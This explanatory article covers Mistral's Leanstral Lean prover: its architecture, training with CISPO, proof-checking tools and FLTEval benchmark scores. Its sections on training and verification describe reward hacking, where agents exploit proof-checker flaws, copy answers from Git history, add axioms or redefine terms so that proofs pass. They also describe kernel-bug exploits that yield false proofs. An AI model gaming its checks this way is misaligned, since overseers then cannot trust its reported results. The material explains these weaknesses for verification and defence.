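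In the launch post's other demonstration, Leanstral translated definitions from Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. The definitions came from a Princeton course page and describe a small imperative language, in which programs are sequences of commands that change variables. The language has assignments, `if` and `while`.

The definitions fix the meaning of each command by relating the state before it runs to the state afterwards. The `while` command has two rules. If the condition is false, the loop ends and the state stays the same. If it is true, the body runs once and the whole loop runs again from the new state. A relation is convenient because a `while` loop may run forever and so have no final state, whereas an ordinary Lean function has to finish.

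Leanstral converted the rules and recreated their special notation. Mistral then gave it theorem statements in Rocq without their proofs, and it translated and proved some, including the one about `plus2`. A person still has to compare the translated rules with the originals. This language is standard teaching material, and Leanstral may well have seen similar definitions in training, so translating an unfamiliar Rocq project would be a harder test.

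### Why repeated attempts are cheap

Leanstral is a mixture-of-experts model, so it processes each token with only a fraction of its weights, while an ordinary language model uses nearly all of them. Parts of Leanstral are divided into 128 blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects 4 of them for each token. Because other parts of the model process every token, about 5% of the parameters are active for each one, even though only about 3% of the experts are.

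As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. That is about 13 billion operations per token for Leanstral, compared with 238 billion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters. The difference adds up when one proof takes millions of tokens.

Low cost per token is particularly useful when a machine can check the results. Lean can check ten attempts at a proof and reject the failures, whereas a person would have to read ten versions of an essay to pick the best. A cheaper model can therefore make up for being less reliable on each attempt by making more attempts.

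The saving applies only to the model's work. Lean still has to compile the code after each change, and a large project takes a while. Mistral's suggested settings allow a single shell command to run for up to 20 minutes.

### Running it on one's own hardware

The whole model has to be in memory because generating the next token may require any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 119 billion parameters take up about 238 gigabytes. The model card's launch command splits the model across four graphics processors. The command doesn't specify a type, but four 80-gigabyte processors would hold the weights in that format and leave some room for the context. This setup is a server for a company or university department, with far more memory than an ordinary laptop.

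The server runs vLLM 0.24 or later. The user enters the server's address in a Vibe settings file, which also turns on the model's reasoning mode. Lean itself runs on the machine with the project. The lean-lsp-mcp instructions on PyPI recommend building the project before starting the agent, because some programs time out during the first build.

Self-hosting the model isn't enough to keep a project private, because the search tools send queries to public websites. The tool that looks for applicable theorems sends the current goal, which may reveal what the code does. A firm can switch these tools off or host some of them itself. Loogle, for example, runs locally on Linux and macOS with about two gigabytes of disk space.

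## How was it trained, and how much of that is public?

Leanstral began as Mistral Small 4, which according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) merged Mistral's separate chat, reasoning and coding models into one. Mistral AI describes three further stages of training for Leanstral 1.5: mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its announcement covers them in only a few short paragraphs, but there is a fuller technical report, LeanstralReport.pdf, in the GitHub repository for Mistral's proof checker. Jana, Hoang and colleagues, who retrained Leanstral 1.5 for their own project, summarise that report in *AIProver* (2026).

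### The three stages

In mid-training, a model keeps learning to predict the next token of existing text, as in its original training, but on a narrower collection. Leanstral's mid-training included 6.5 billion tokens of Lean, according to Jana and colleagues. That is small for the field, but there is far less Lean in the world than ordinary text and code. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which introduced the reinforcement learning method that Mistral uses, reports 7.5 trillion tokens for the equivalent stage of a general reasoning model.

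In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. About half of the tokens at this stage came from traces of Lean agents, which are records of their sessions, including tool calls and results. Mistral filtered the traces to remove false claims of success and refusals to do the task, which the model could otherwise have learned to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying examples. A program grades the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Lean suits this well because it can grade a proof without a person reading it.

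The sequence is fairly standard. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to build coding agents, and MiniMax put its model through all three stages. Leanstral differs mainly in its two kinds of practice task, which researchers call environments.

### Prove it or disprove it

In the first environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, gets the Lean compiler's response and tries again. The attempt ends when a proof compiles or the model runs out of budget.

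The model could succeed on the false claim from the first Lean example, that `a < larger a b` for all natural numbers, only by submitting a disproof such as `not_always`.

Allowing disproofs means that nobody has to confirm beforehand that each collected statement is true, so the collection can include machine translations from English, which sometimes come out false. It also gives the model practice at recognising goals that can't be proved, which is useful in real projects, where people often state a lemma slightly wrong.

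### Finish the work in a repository

The second environment resembles the sessions described in the previous section. The model starts with the same kinds of tools in a file system that contains a Lean project. A task may involve completing a partial proof, which can require new lemmas. It may also run long enough for the scaffold to compact the context several times. At the end, Mistral's version of the SafeVerify program checks the result against a list of target theorems.

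Jana and colleagues report that this training took place inside Mistral Vibe, the same scaffold that the model's users run. They also report that proofs containing `sorry` or extra axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) received no reward. One environment gave partial credit for writing a block of reasoning.

The agent can add lemmas or restructure the argument, as long as it proves the theorems on the target list. But it is graded only at the end, perhaps after hundreds of tool calls, and the grade doesn't identify which calls helped.

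### How a grade changes the model

Training uses CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) to update the model based on the grades. MiniMax published it in June 2025 as a modification of two older methods, PPO and GRPO.

For each task $q$, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which earn rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$. CISPO borrows from GRPO the idea of comparing each attempt with the rest of its group:

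$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

This number is the advantage of attempt $i$. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, including those in dead ends. If one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each token in the successful attempt then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in the other attempts gets −0.58.

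Generating attempts is slow, so training uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. The importance sampling weight, the "IS" in the name, measures how far it has moved on each token:

$$r_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights that produced the attempts. The expression $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the current model assigns to a token, given the task and all earlier tokens. A ratio of 3 means the token has become three times as likely.

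CISPO adjusts $\theta$ to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} A_i\,\text{sg}(w_{i,t})\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

$$w_{i,t} = \text{clip}\left(r_{i,t}(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and attempts, $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group's attempts, and $w_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio. "Clip" replaces any ratio outside the two limits set by the $\epsilon$ values with the nearer limit. "Sg", for stop-gradient, makes the training program treat the clipped ratio as a fixed number, so that an update changes only the log-probability at the end.

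PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio, but for each token they use

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the probability of a token in the successful attempt has risen from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, so the two candidates are $3 \times 1.73 = 5.20$ and $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$. The minimum, 2.08, stays constant under small changes to the weights, so the token doesn't influence the update.

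Under CISPO, the same 2.08 multiplies the log-probability, and the token still contributes to the update. The table gives the strength of the push on four tokens before averaging, where a positive push makes the token more likely. In this example, CISPO has the same upper limit of 1.2 and no effective lower limit, which is how MiniMax ran it.

| Token | Old and new probability | Ratio | PPO or GRPO | CISPO |
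|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, successful attempt | 1%, 3% | 3.00 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Common, successful attempt | 90%, 93% | 1.03 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Rare, failed attempt | 1%, 3% | 3.00 | −1.73 | −0.69 |
| Already discouraged, failed attempt | 10%, 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.29 |

The methods give the same result for the common token, and most tokens are like it. MiniMax made the change because of rare tokens like the one in the first row. In its experiments, words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" were rare but often marked the point where the model changed course. Their ratios jumped after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these words were left out of most of the training. In a Lean proof, the rare token might begin the name of an obscure lemma that makes the argument work.

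*MiniMax-M1* tested the methods by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a competition with whole-number answers, CISPO beat GRPO and matched DAPO, a more recent variant, in half as many training steps. This is decent evidence that CISPO works for short mathematical answers, but agents that edit files for hours may behave differently. CISPO's clipped weights also make its updates slightly biased, a tradeoff MiniMax accepts. Mistral's announcement doesn't compare CISPO with other methods or give the group size and clipping limits.

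No kind of clipping helps when all of a group's attempts fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Jana and colleagues point this out about provers rewarded only for passing or failing. In their training, they gave partial credit, from 0.05 for a file that Lean rejects up to 1 for a complete proof of the right theorem. A prover graded only on success needs tasks that it can solve some of the time, and the first two stages of training help it reach that level.

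### Cheating during training

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the grader, including things its designers would call cheating. People found, for example, that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited a flaw in Lean. Afterwards, in May 2025, the Lean forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) warned that a model will find any flaw in its proof checker if it explores enough. Training then reinforces the exploit. This is the argument for grading with SafeVerify, which Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page describes as safer than relying on the compiler alone.

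A stricter checker doesn't stop an agent from copying the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that, instead of writing the code themselves, recovered it from compiled packages and other leftover copies or looked up the fix in the project's Git history, its record of past changes. In one environment during an early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts. The researchers removed the leaks they identified and protected the test files.

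Leanstral's repository tasks could have the same weakness. If Mistral made them by deleting proofs from existing projects, the originals might still be in the Git history. SafeVerify would accept a copied proof because it is valid, but the model would have learned to search for proofs instead of writing them. Mistral's announcement doesn't discuss how the company built the tasks or how often the model tried to cheat.

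### What is known of the March version?

Much less is public about how the March version was trained than about Leanstral 1.5. In the launch post, Mistral AI wrote that it had trained the model for "operating in realistic formal repositories" and promised a technical report. It didn't describe the three stages or the two environments, so it would be a guess to assume that both versions were trained the same way.

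The relation between the two versions is also unclear. Mistral AI lists both under Mistral Small 4 on its legal pages, and Jana and colleagues' summary also starts from that model. But Mistral AI names the March version as the base model in the model card for Leanstral 1.5. Either the new training continued from the March weights, and so built on whatever Mistral did before March, or the card simply links the model to its predecessor.

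### Is it open source?

Anyone can download the weights of Leanstral 1.5, its technical report, the modified SafeVerify, and FLTEval, Mistral's benchmark for proof engineering. Mistral promised FLTEval in March and released it in full in July. It has not released the training data or the means of repeating the training. Mistral's help pages state that it doesn't disclose its datasets and keeps its "training logic" proprietary, to protect its intellectual property and maintain quality. NVIDIA's page for Mistral Small 4 lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, found no information about how the company acquires data.

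The EU's AI Act may make a little more information public, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Mistral classes Mistral Small 4 as a general-purpose model and Leanstral as a specialised one. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) evaluates a summary Mistral published for one of its smaller models, but it isn't clear whether one exists for Mistral Small 4.

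Mistral calls Leanstral open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires the developer to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The same requirements apply to anything described as "open source weights".

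Leanstral meets the first requirement because its weights are released under the Apache licence. It fails the other two as long as the training code and the description of the data stay private. A technical report that gives token counts and filtering rules only partly meets the data requirement, because the definition requires the provenance of all the data and a list of every public source.

Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, developers can pass this test without releasing data they can't legally share, provided they describe it in detail. Some critics wanted all training data to be public. When volunteers tried out the definition, OLMo from the research institute AI2 passed and Mistral's earlier Mixtral didn't. The organisation doesn't certify models, so there is no official verdict on Leanstral, but its definition supports Willison's choice of "open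 weight".

The weights are enough for many purposes. Jana and colleagues started from Leanstral 1.5 and a modified version of Vibe, which together solved 15.7% of their research-level translation tasks within four attempts. Without Mistral's data or training code, they raised this to 22.6% by improving only the scaffold, and to 36.7% by further training the model alongside the scaffold.

Without a list of the training data, nobody outside Mistral can check what the model was trained on. Lean can still verify any individual proof, wherever it came from, but the benchmark scores are harder to interpret. FLTEval consists of changes to a public repository, so the model may have trained on some of the answers.

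## How is a finished proof checked?

The sample answer in Mistral AI's model card includes a false claim that a single move takes a counter from 0 to any positive number. In place of a proof, it has only a comment that the claim is trivial, by induction.

The counter's definition is fine, and Lean can use it to refute the claim:

```lean
inductive CounterTrans : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | valid (n : Nat) : CounterTrans n (n + 1)

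theorem one_step {a b : Nat} (h : CounterTrans a b) : b = a + 1 := by
  cases h
  rfl

theorem claim_is_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n > 0 → CounterTrans 0 n := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (one_step (h 2 (by decide))) (by decide)
```

`CounterTrans a b` means that the counter can go from `a` to `b` in one move. The theorem `one_step` proves that every move adds exactly 1. The last theorem shows that applying the claim to 2 would give the false equation 2 = 0 + 1, so no valid proof of the claim can exist, by induction or any other method.

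The intended statement was probably that a chain of moves leads from 0 to any positive number. Induction proves that, but `CounterTrans` describes single moves. An earlier attempt in the same answer also lets the counter double its value, but the claim still fails at 2 because doubling 0 gives 0.

The word "trivial" in this answer is only a prediction until Lean has accepted a proof. A hurried reader could easily accept the answer anyway, because the explanation is fluent and people usually prove such lemmas by induction.

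### Why "it compiles" is too weak a test

A file that compiles is much better evidence, but the agent may not have proved what the user asked for. The Lean Language Reference's guide *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even without malicious intent, since training can reinforce exploits.

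The simplest failure is a `sorry` somewhere else. Suppose an agent leaves a gap in the false theorem about `larger` from the first Lean example, then uses it:

```lean
theorem left_lt_larger (a b : Nat) : a < larger a b := by
  sorry

theorem three_lt : 3 < larger 3 3 := left_lt_larger 3 3
```

Lean's editor extension puts blue double ticks beside the false theorem `three_lt` because its proof does follow from the theorem above it. The command `#print axioms three_lt` shows that the proof is incomplete by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean records for a `sorry`.

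The same command shows axioms that the agent has added. According to Lean's *Axioms*, an axiom only has to be a well-formed statement, so an agent could declare as an axiom the statement it was supposed to prove.

Listing axioms doesn't reveal whether the agent has changed the theorem's meaning by redefining a term in it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example with `IsGreatest`, which normally requires a number to belong to a set and to be at least as large as everything else in it. An agent that redefines `IsGreatest` to require only membership can "prove" that 5 is the greatest number from 1 to 10 without changing the text of the theorem.

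An agent can also tamper with Lean's environment, the record of definitions and theorems Lean has accepted so far. Lean files can contain code that runs during compilation, which is how people write new tactics. This code can also use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. lean4checker catches this by reading the compiled file and checking its declarations with the kernel.

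The choice of check can change a model's score considerably. Lwin tested coding agents on 100 proof tasks from software repositories. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 at a very high effort setting, solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 when Lwin allowed only Lean's standard axioms. The agent may not have introduced the disallowed axioms in the other 11 proofs, because lemmas already in a repository can depend on `sorry` or extra axioms.

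### What SafeVerify compares

SafeVerify, the program Mistral adapted for training, combines several of these checks. It takes two compiled files. The target file contains the statements to prove, with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs, and the submission contains the agent's work. Reservoir describes the procedure:

1. SafeVerify replays the declarations in both files through the kernel, as lean4checker does.
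2. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The kind matters because an agent could otherwise replace a theorem with an axiom.
3. It checks that the definitions have the same bodies, except where the target's definition depends on `sorry`.
4. It rejects anything in the submission that depends on an axiom outside a list of three.

In the earlier task about adding the numbers from 1 to `n`, the target would contain `slowSum`, `fastSum` and the unproved theorem `fast_eq_slow`. Leanstral's submission could add the helper lemma `two_mul_slowSum`, because SafeVerify allows extra declarations. If Leanstral redefined `fastSum n` as `slowSum n`, the theorem would become trivial, but SafeVerify would report that the definition's value had changed. SafeVerify would also report a change in the theorem's type if Leanstral replaced its statement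 with `fastSum n = fastSum n`.

The three permitted axioms are standard in Lean, and Mathlib uses them throughout:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` is for types built by treating certain values as the same, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. It makes those values equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type known to have one, without a method for finding it. Lean derives from it the rule that every statement is either true or false.

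This list excludes proofs that use `native_decide`, a faster variant of the `decide` tactic. It compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the answer through an extra axiom, so the kernel has no full proof to check. The proof then relies on Lean's compiler and on any faster code that a library substitutes for its definitions.

SafeVerify's documentation lists several of its gaps. The tool doesn't check for the keywords that substitute other code for a definition when a program runs. Code that runs during compilation could change files on the computer before SafeVerify starts, so the documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. SafeVerify also trusts imported files unless the user modifies the script.

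An agent like Leanstral can edit a whole repository, including files that the target imports. If it weakened a definition in one of those files, the theorem would keep the same name and visible type, and the standard SafeVerify would probably accept it. A careful user would have to restore every file the agent wasn't supposed to change before running the check.

Mistral's fork (its own modified copy) may fix some of this, but the company's July announcement doesn't describe the changes. Neither does the fork's page on Reservoir, which carries an older copy of the original documentation. Anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare the code.

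### A false proof that passed

In January 2026, SafeVerify accepted a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson (2026) posted it on Lean's discussion forum in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Code in the proof ran during compilation and created a corrupted number in memory. The kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about whether this number was larger than another, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof also passed lean4checker, and `#print axioms` listed only `propext`.

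SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix about five and a half hours later. SafeVerify already banned definitions marked `unsafe`, which can bypass Lean's normal guarantees, but it missed the trick because it searched for them after the replay, which skips them. The fix moved the search ahead of the replay.

Comparator, a newer tool from the non-profit that develops Lean, rejected Hanson's proof. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify load Lean's compiled files straight into memory, including any corrupted objects. Comparator first has another program write the proof out as text, then reads the text back. This turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in the thread that everyday Lean is fast partly because it assumes a well-meaning user. He thought attacks through compiled files were probably impossible, or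 very hard, to fix within Lean itself.

### How comparator works

The person requesting the proof writes a challenge file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover supplies a solution file. According to its documentation, Comparator compiles both in a sandbox and exports them as text. It then checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on, including the underlying definitions, is identical in both versions. This would catch the altered `IsGreatest`, even in an imported file. Finally, it checks the axioms and runs Lean's kernel on the exported solution. Users can also have it run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

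Comparator's guarantee depends on several conditions. One is that the user has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because code in the solution could have altered the challenge file. This condition is hard for Leanstral's users to meet, since the agent repeatedly compiles its work inside their project. To get the full guarantee, a user would have to keep the challenge file where the agent can't write to it and run comparator on a clean system.

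Lean's own leaderboard for AI provers, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, uses a similar separation. It accepts only solutions that pass comparator, whether or not the proofs are readable. The project's instructions, lean-eval's *lean eval*, tell solvers to write in their own files and leave the challenge file unchanged, and also mention checks with nanoda.

Comparator can't fully check a task that leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The prover must supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover could give the hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its developers require an additional check of such solutions, possibly by a person.

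Lwin gives a job like this to a second AI session, which recompiles each proof and looks for weakened statements and circular arguments without seeing how the first session worked. In a test on 672 university competition problems, the reviewing session approved 662 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. The review cost an average of $1.20 per problem, about a quarter of the total.

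Most people don't need all of these checks. In the thread about Hanson's proof, another Lean user, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone except AI companies should worry about rigged proofs. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes, although it also classes unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. If a programmer reads Leanstral's changes, listing the axioms and running lean4checker is probably enough. A company that accepts thousands of proofs unread has about as much reason to use comparator as a competition organiser does.

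### When the kernel itself is wrong

Every check so far relies on a kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's kernel. One bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted. Such a program could already do this in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July.

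The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a flaw in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

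*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes much of De Moura's post-mortem, which explains the flaw. Lean lets users define new types with parameters, such as "numbers" in "list of numbers". When one type definition contained another in a certain way, the kernel built a temporary helper type. If a parameter wasn't used in the data itself, it disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof hid an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean normally catches invalid expressions before they reach the kernel, so the proof needed code that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

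Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. The release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug could be used to get past even comparator. nanoda didn't have the bug, but a week-old version also accepted Kumar's file. It checked the hidden expression, but an unrelated bug made it accept that particular one.

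nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. De Moura concluded that a second kernel is still worth running, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each, but that users must keep both up to date.

A second kernel helps less if it copies the first. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same flaw as the official one because it had copied its method for handling these types. But many other checkers now exist. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed more than 30, including some written in Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Its tests contained 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel got all of them right, while one written in Fortran accepted six of the invalid proofs. The site made the July bug a permanent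 test, described in *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

Running a second checker also takes little processor time. By the site's estimate, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, nanoda needs 16, and the fastest checker needs about one. A perfect score shows only that a checker resists the tricks people have thought of so far, and they keep finding more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Kumar's and one other could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more, found through adversarial testing with AI.

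That makes eight in under two months, not counting a flaw outside the kernel that Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes. The rate is probably due more to better searching than to worse code, because AI helped find several of the flaws. This also makes it more plausible that a model could exploit such flaws during training.

### Is Lean a "perfect verifier"?

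In the March launch post, Mistral AI called Lean "a perfect verifier" for sorting Leanstral's repeated attempts. That exaggerates only slightly for this purpose. An ordinary mistake, like the one about the counter, has almost no chance of passing Lean's check, because the false proofs of 2026 took deliberate effort to construct.

Taken literally, the phrase was wrong when Mistral published it. *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, from the security company VulnCheck, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to the July bug and rates it as medium severity. Every release available in March would therefore have accepted a proof of `False` that exploited the bug. Even a flawless kernel would not catch errors in the specification or bugs in the software that runs the program.

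If nobody intends to read a proof, the user should write the statement themselves, store it where the agent can't edit it, and run comparator with current versions of Lean and nanoda. A false proof would then have to pass two separately written, up-to-date kernels. Kumar's false proof passed both kernels, but at least one of them was an outdated version.

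## What does FLTEval measure, and how did the March version score?

Mistral built FLTEval, its benchmark for proof engineering, from pull requests to a public project that is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers `a`, `b` and `c` satisfy `aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ` when `n` is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995.

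### The project behind the benchmark

Kevin Buzzard launched the project at Imperial College London in 2024. He wants more from it than a finished proof. In *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Buzzard (2025) wrote that he was also extending Mathlib, training people and writing idiomatic code, in the style experienced Lean users expect. For now, the project assumes some major results from the literature and leaves their proofs for later. One of these proofs takes up a 100-page paper by the number theorist Barry Mazur.

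Buzzard divides the remaining work into pieces that other people can take on, and said in *Outstanding Tasks, V5* (Buzzard, 2024) that he would post them as GitHub issues. That day's piece was a theorem from one of Bourbaki's algebra textbooks. Contributors submit their work as pull requests. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, had counted 744 pull requests when it last updated its entry.

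Some of this work requires objects that Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard (2024), in *LLM generation of proofs in FLT project?*, described an exercise that introduced two new number systems, ZHat and QHat, on the way to defining a kind of modular form. New definitions make the work harder for AI. Buzzard pointed out that a small lemma in the project may be about an object he has only just defined, which won't be in a model's training data. Competition problems rarely have this difficulty, because they use familiar objects.

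### From pull requests to scores

Mistral AI wrote in its launch post that FLTEval tests models on "completing all formal proofs and correctly defining new mathematical concepts" in each pull request. Neither that post nor the July announcement gives the number of tasks, the scoring rule or the method for grading definitions.

The scoring rule could change the results a lot. An agent that proves nine of the ten theorems in a pull request would get 90% if Mistral gives credit for each theorem, but nothing if the agent has to finish the whole pull request. The word "all" suggests the stricter rule, but this is a guess because Mistral calls the results scores, not percentages.

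Definitions are harder to grade than proofs, because Lean accepts any definition that makes sense as code. For example, an element of ZHat assigns a remainder to every positive whole number, and these remainders have to agree with each other. If the remainder on division by 6 is 5, the remainder on division by 3 must be 2. An agent that left out this condition would define a larger number system, but the definition would still compile, and the agent could still prove the usual rules of addition and multiplication for that system.

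Theorems about ZHat would catch some mistakes of this kind. In the real ZHat, doubling an element gives 0 only if the element is 0. This rule fails in the larger system, which contains an element whose remainder is 1 on division by 2 and 0 on division by any other number. But the rule also holds for the ordinary integers, so an agent that defined ZHat as the integers would still pass this test.

SafeVerify wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't compare the content of a definition that the target file leaves as `sorry`. If the file includes the definition, the agent has nothing to define. Mistral AI mentions SafeVerify only when discussing training.

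Other benchmarks have dealt with similar problems in several ways:

- They can provide the formal statement and ask only for a proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes such a test, with 248 theorems from two Lean projects.
- They can search automatically for a proof that the model's version is equivalent to a reference. Formal TCS Bench, a set of 143 theorem statements from theoretical computer science, originally did this. The search can miss an equivalence that exists, which would penalise a correct answer.
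- They can have a reviewer judge the meaning. The *Turing Agent* researchers did this for the same 143 statements. *APE-Bench I*, which takes its tasks from changes to Mathlib, combines Lean's compiler with a language model as judge.

Comparisons between models are still informative as long as Mistral graded them all the same way, but a score of 21.9 is much harder to interpret on its own.

### The March results

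Mistral ran Leanstral up to 16 times on the benchmark and reported the results as pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts solves it. The launch post compares these results with three of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Leanstral, 16 attempts | 31.9 | $290 |
| Leanstral, 8 attempts | 31.0 | $145 |
| Leanstral, 4 attempts | 29.3 | $72 |
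| Leanstral, 2 attempts | 26.3 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0 | $184 |
| Leanstral, 1 attempt | 21.9 | $18 |

Mistral also tested three larger open models. With a single attempt, Leanstral beat GLM-5, which scored about 16.6, and Kimi K2.5, which scored about 20.1. Qwen3.5 was the strongest of the three, with 25.4 after four attempts, compared with Leanstral's 29.3.

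Mistral treats four attempts by Qwen3.5 as costing the same as four by Leanstral. Leanstral's attempts are probably cheaper, because Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters and so needs almost three times as much arithmetic per token as Leanstral. Leanstral would lose that advantage only if it used far more tokens per attempt.

### Does the score scale linearly?

Mistral AI wrote that Leanstral "continues to scale linearly" with more attempts. Its own figures contradict this:

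| Attempts | Points gained | Extra cost | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4.4 | $18 | $4 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.0 | $36 | $12 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.7 | $73 | $43 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.9 | $145 | $161 |

If every extra attempt had added 4.4 points, Leanstral would have scored 35.1 after four attempts. Mistral may have meant that the score rises linearly with each doubling of attempts, but it doesn't do that either. If every doubling had added 4.4 points, Leanstral would have scored 39.5 after 16 attempts, almost the same as Opus. In the Hacker News discussion of Mistral AI's launch post, a commenter called igravious also objected that the score "clearly and demonstrably does not" scale linearly.

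Each of the last two gains is a little over half the previous one. If each further doubling added about half as much as the one before, the score would level off near 33, well below Opus's score.

The reason is that some tasks are much harder for Leanstral than others. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

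$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Leanstral scored 31.9 with 16 attempts per task. Assuming the score is a percentage of tasks, it failed roughly two thirds of them on all 16 attempts. If it had a 22% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 98% of them. The actual result is much closer to what it would score if it always solved the same 22% of tasks and never solved the others, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

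### Is Opus 92 times more expensive?

Mistral's launch post describes the cost of Opus as "92 times higher than running Leanstral". That figure compares $1,650 for Opus with $18 for a single Leanstral attempt, which scores 17.7 points lower. With 16 attempts, Leanstral scores 7.7 points below Opus, and Opus costs 5.7 times as much.

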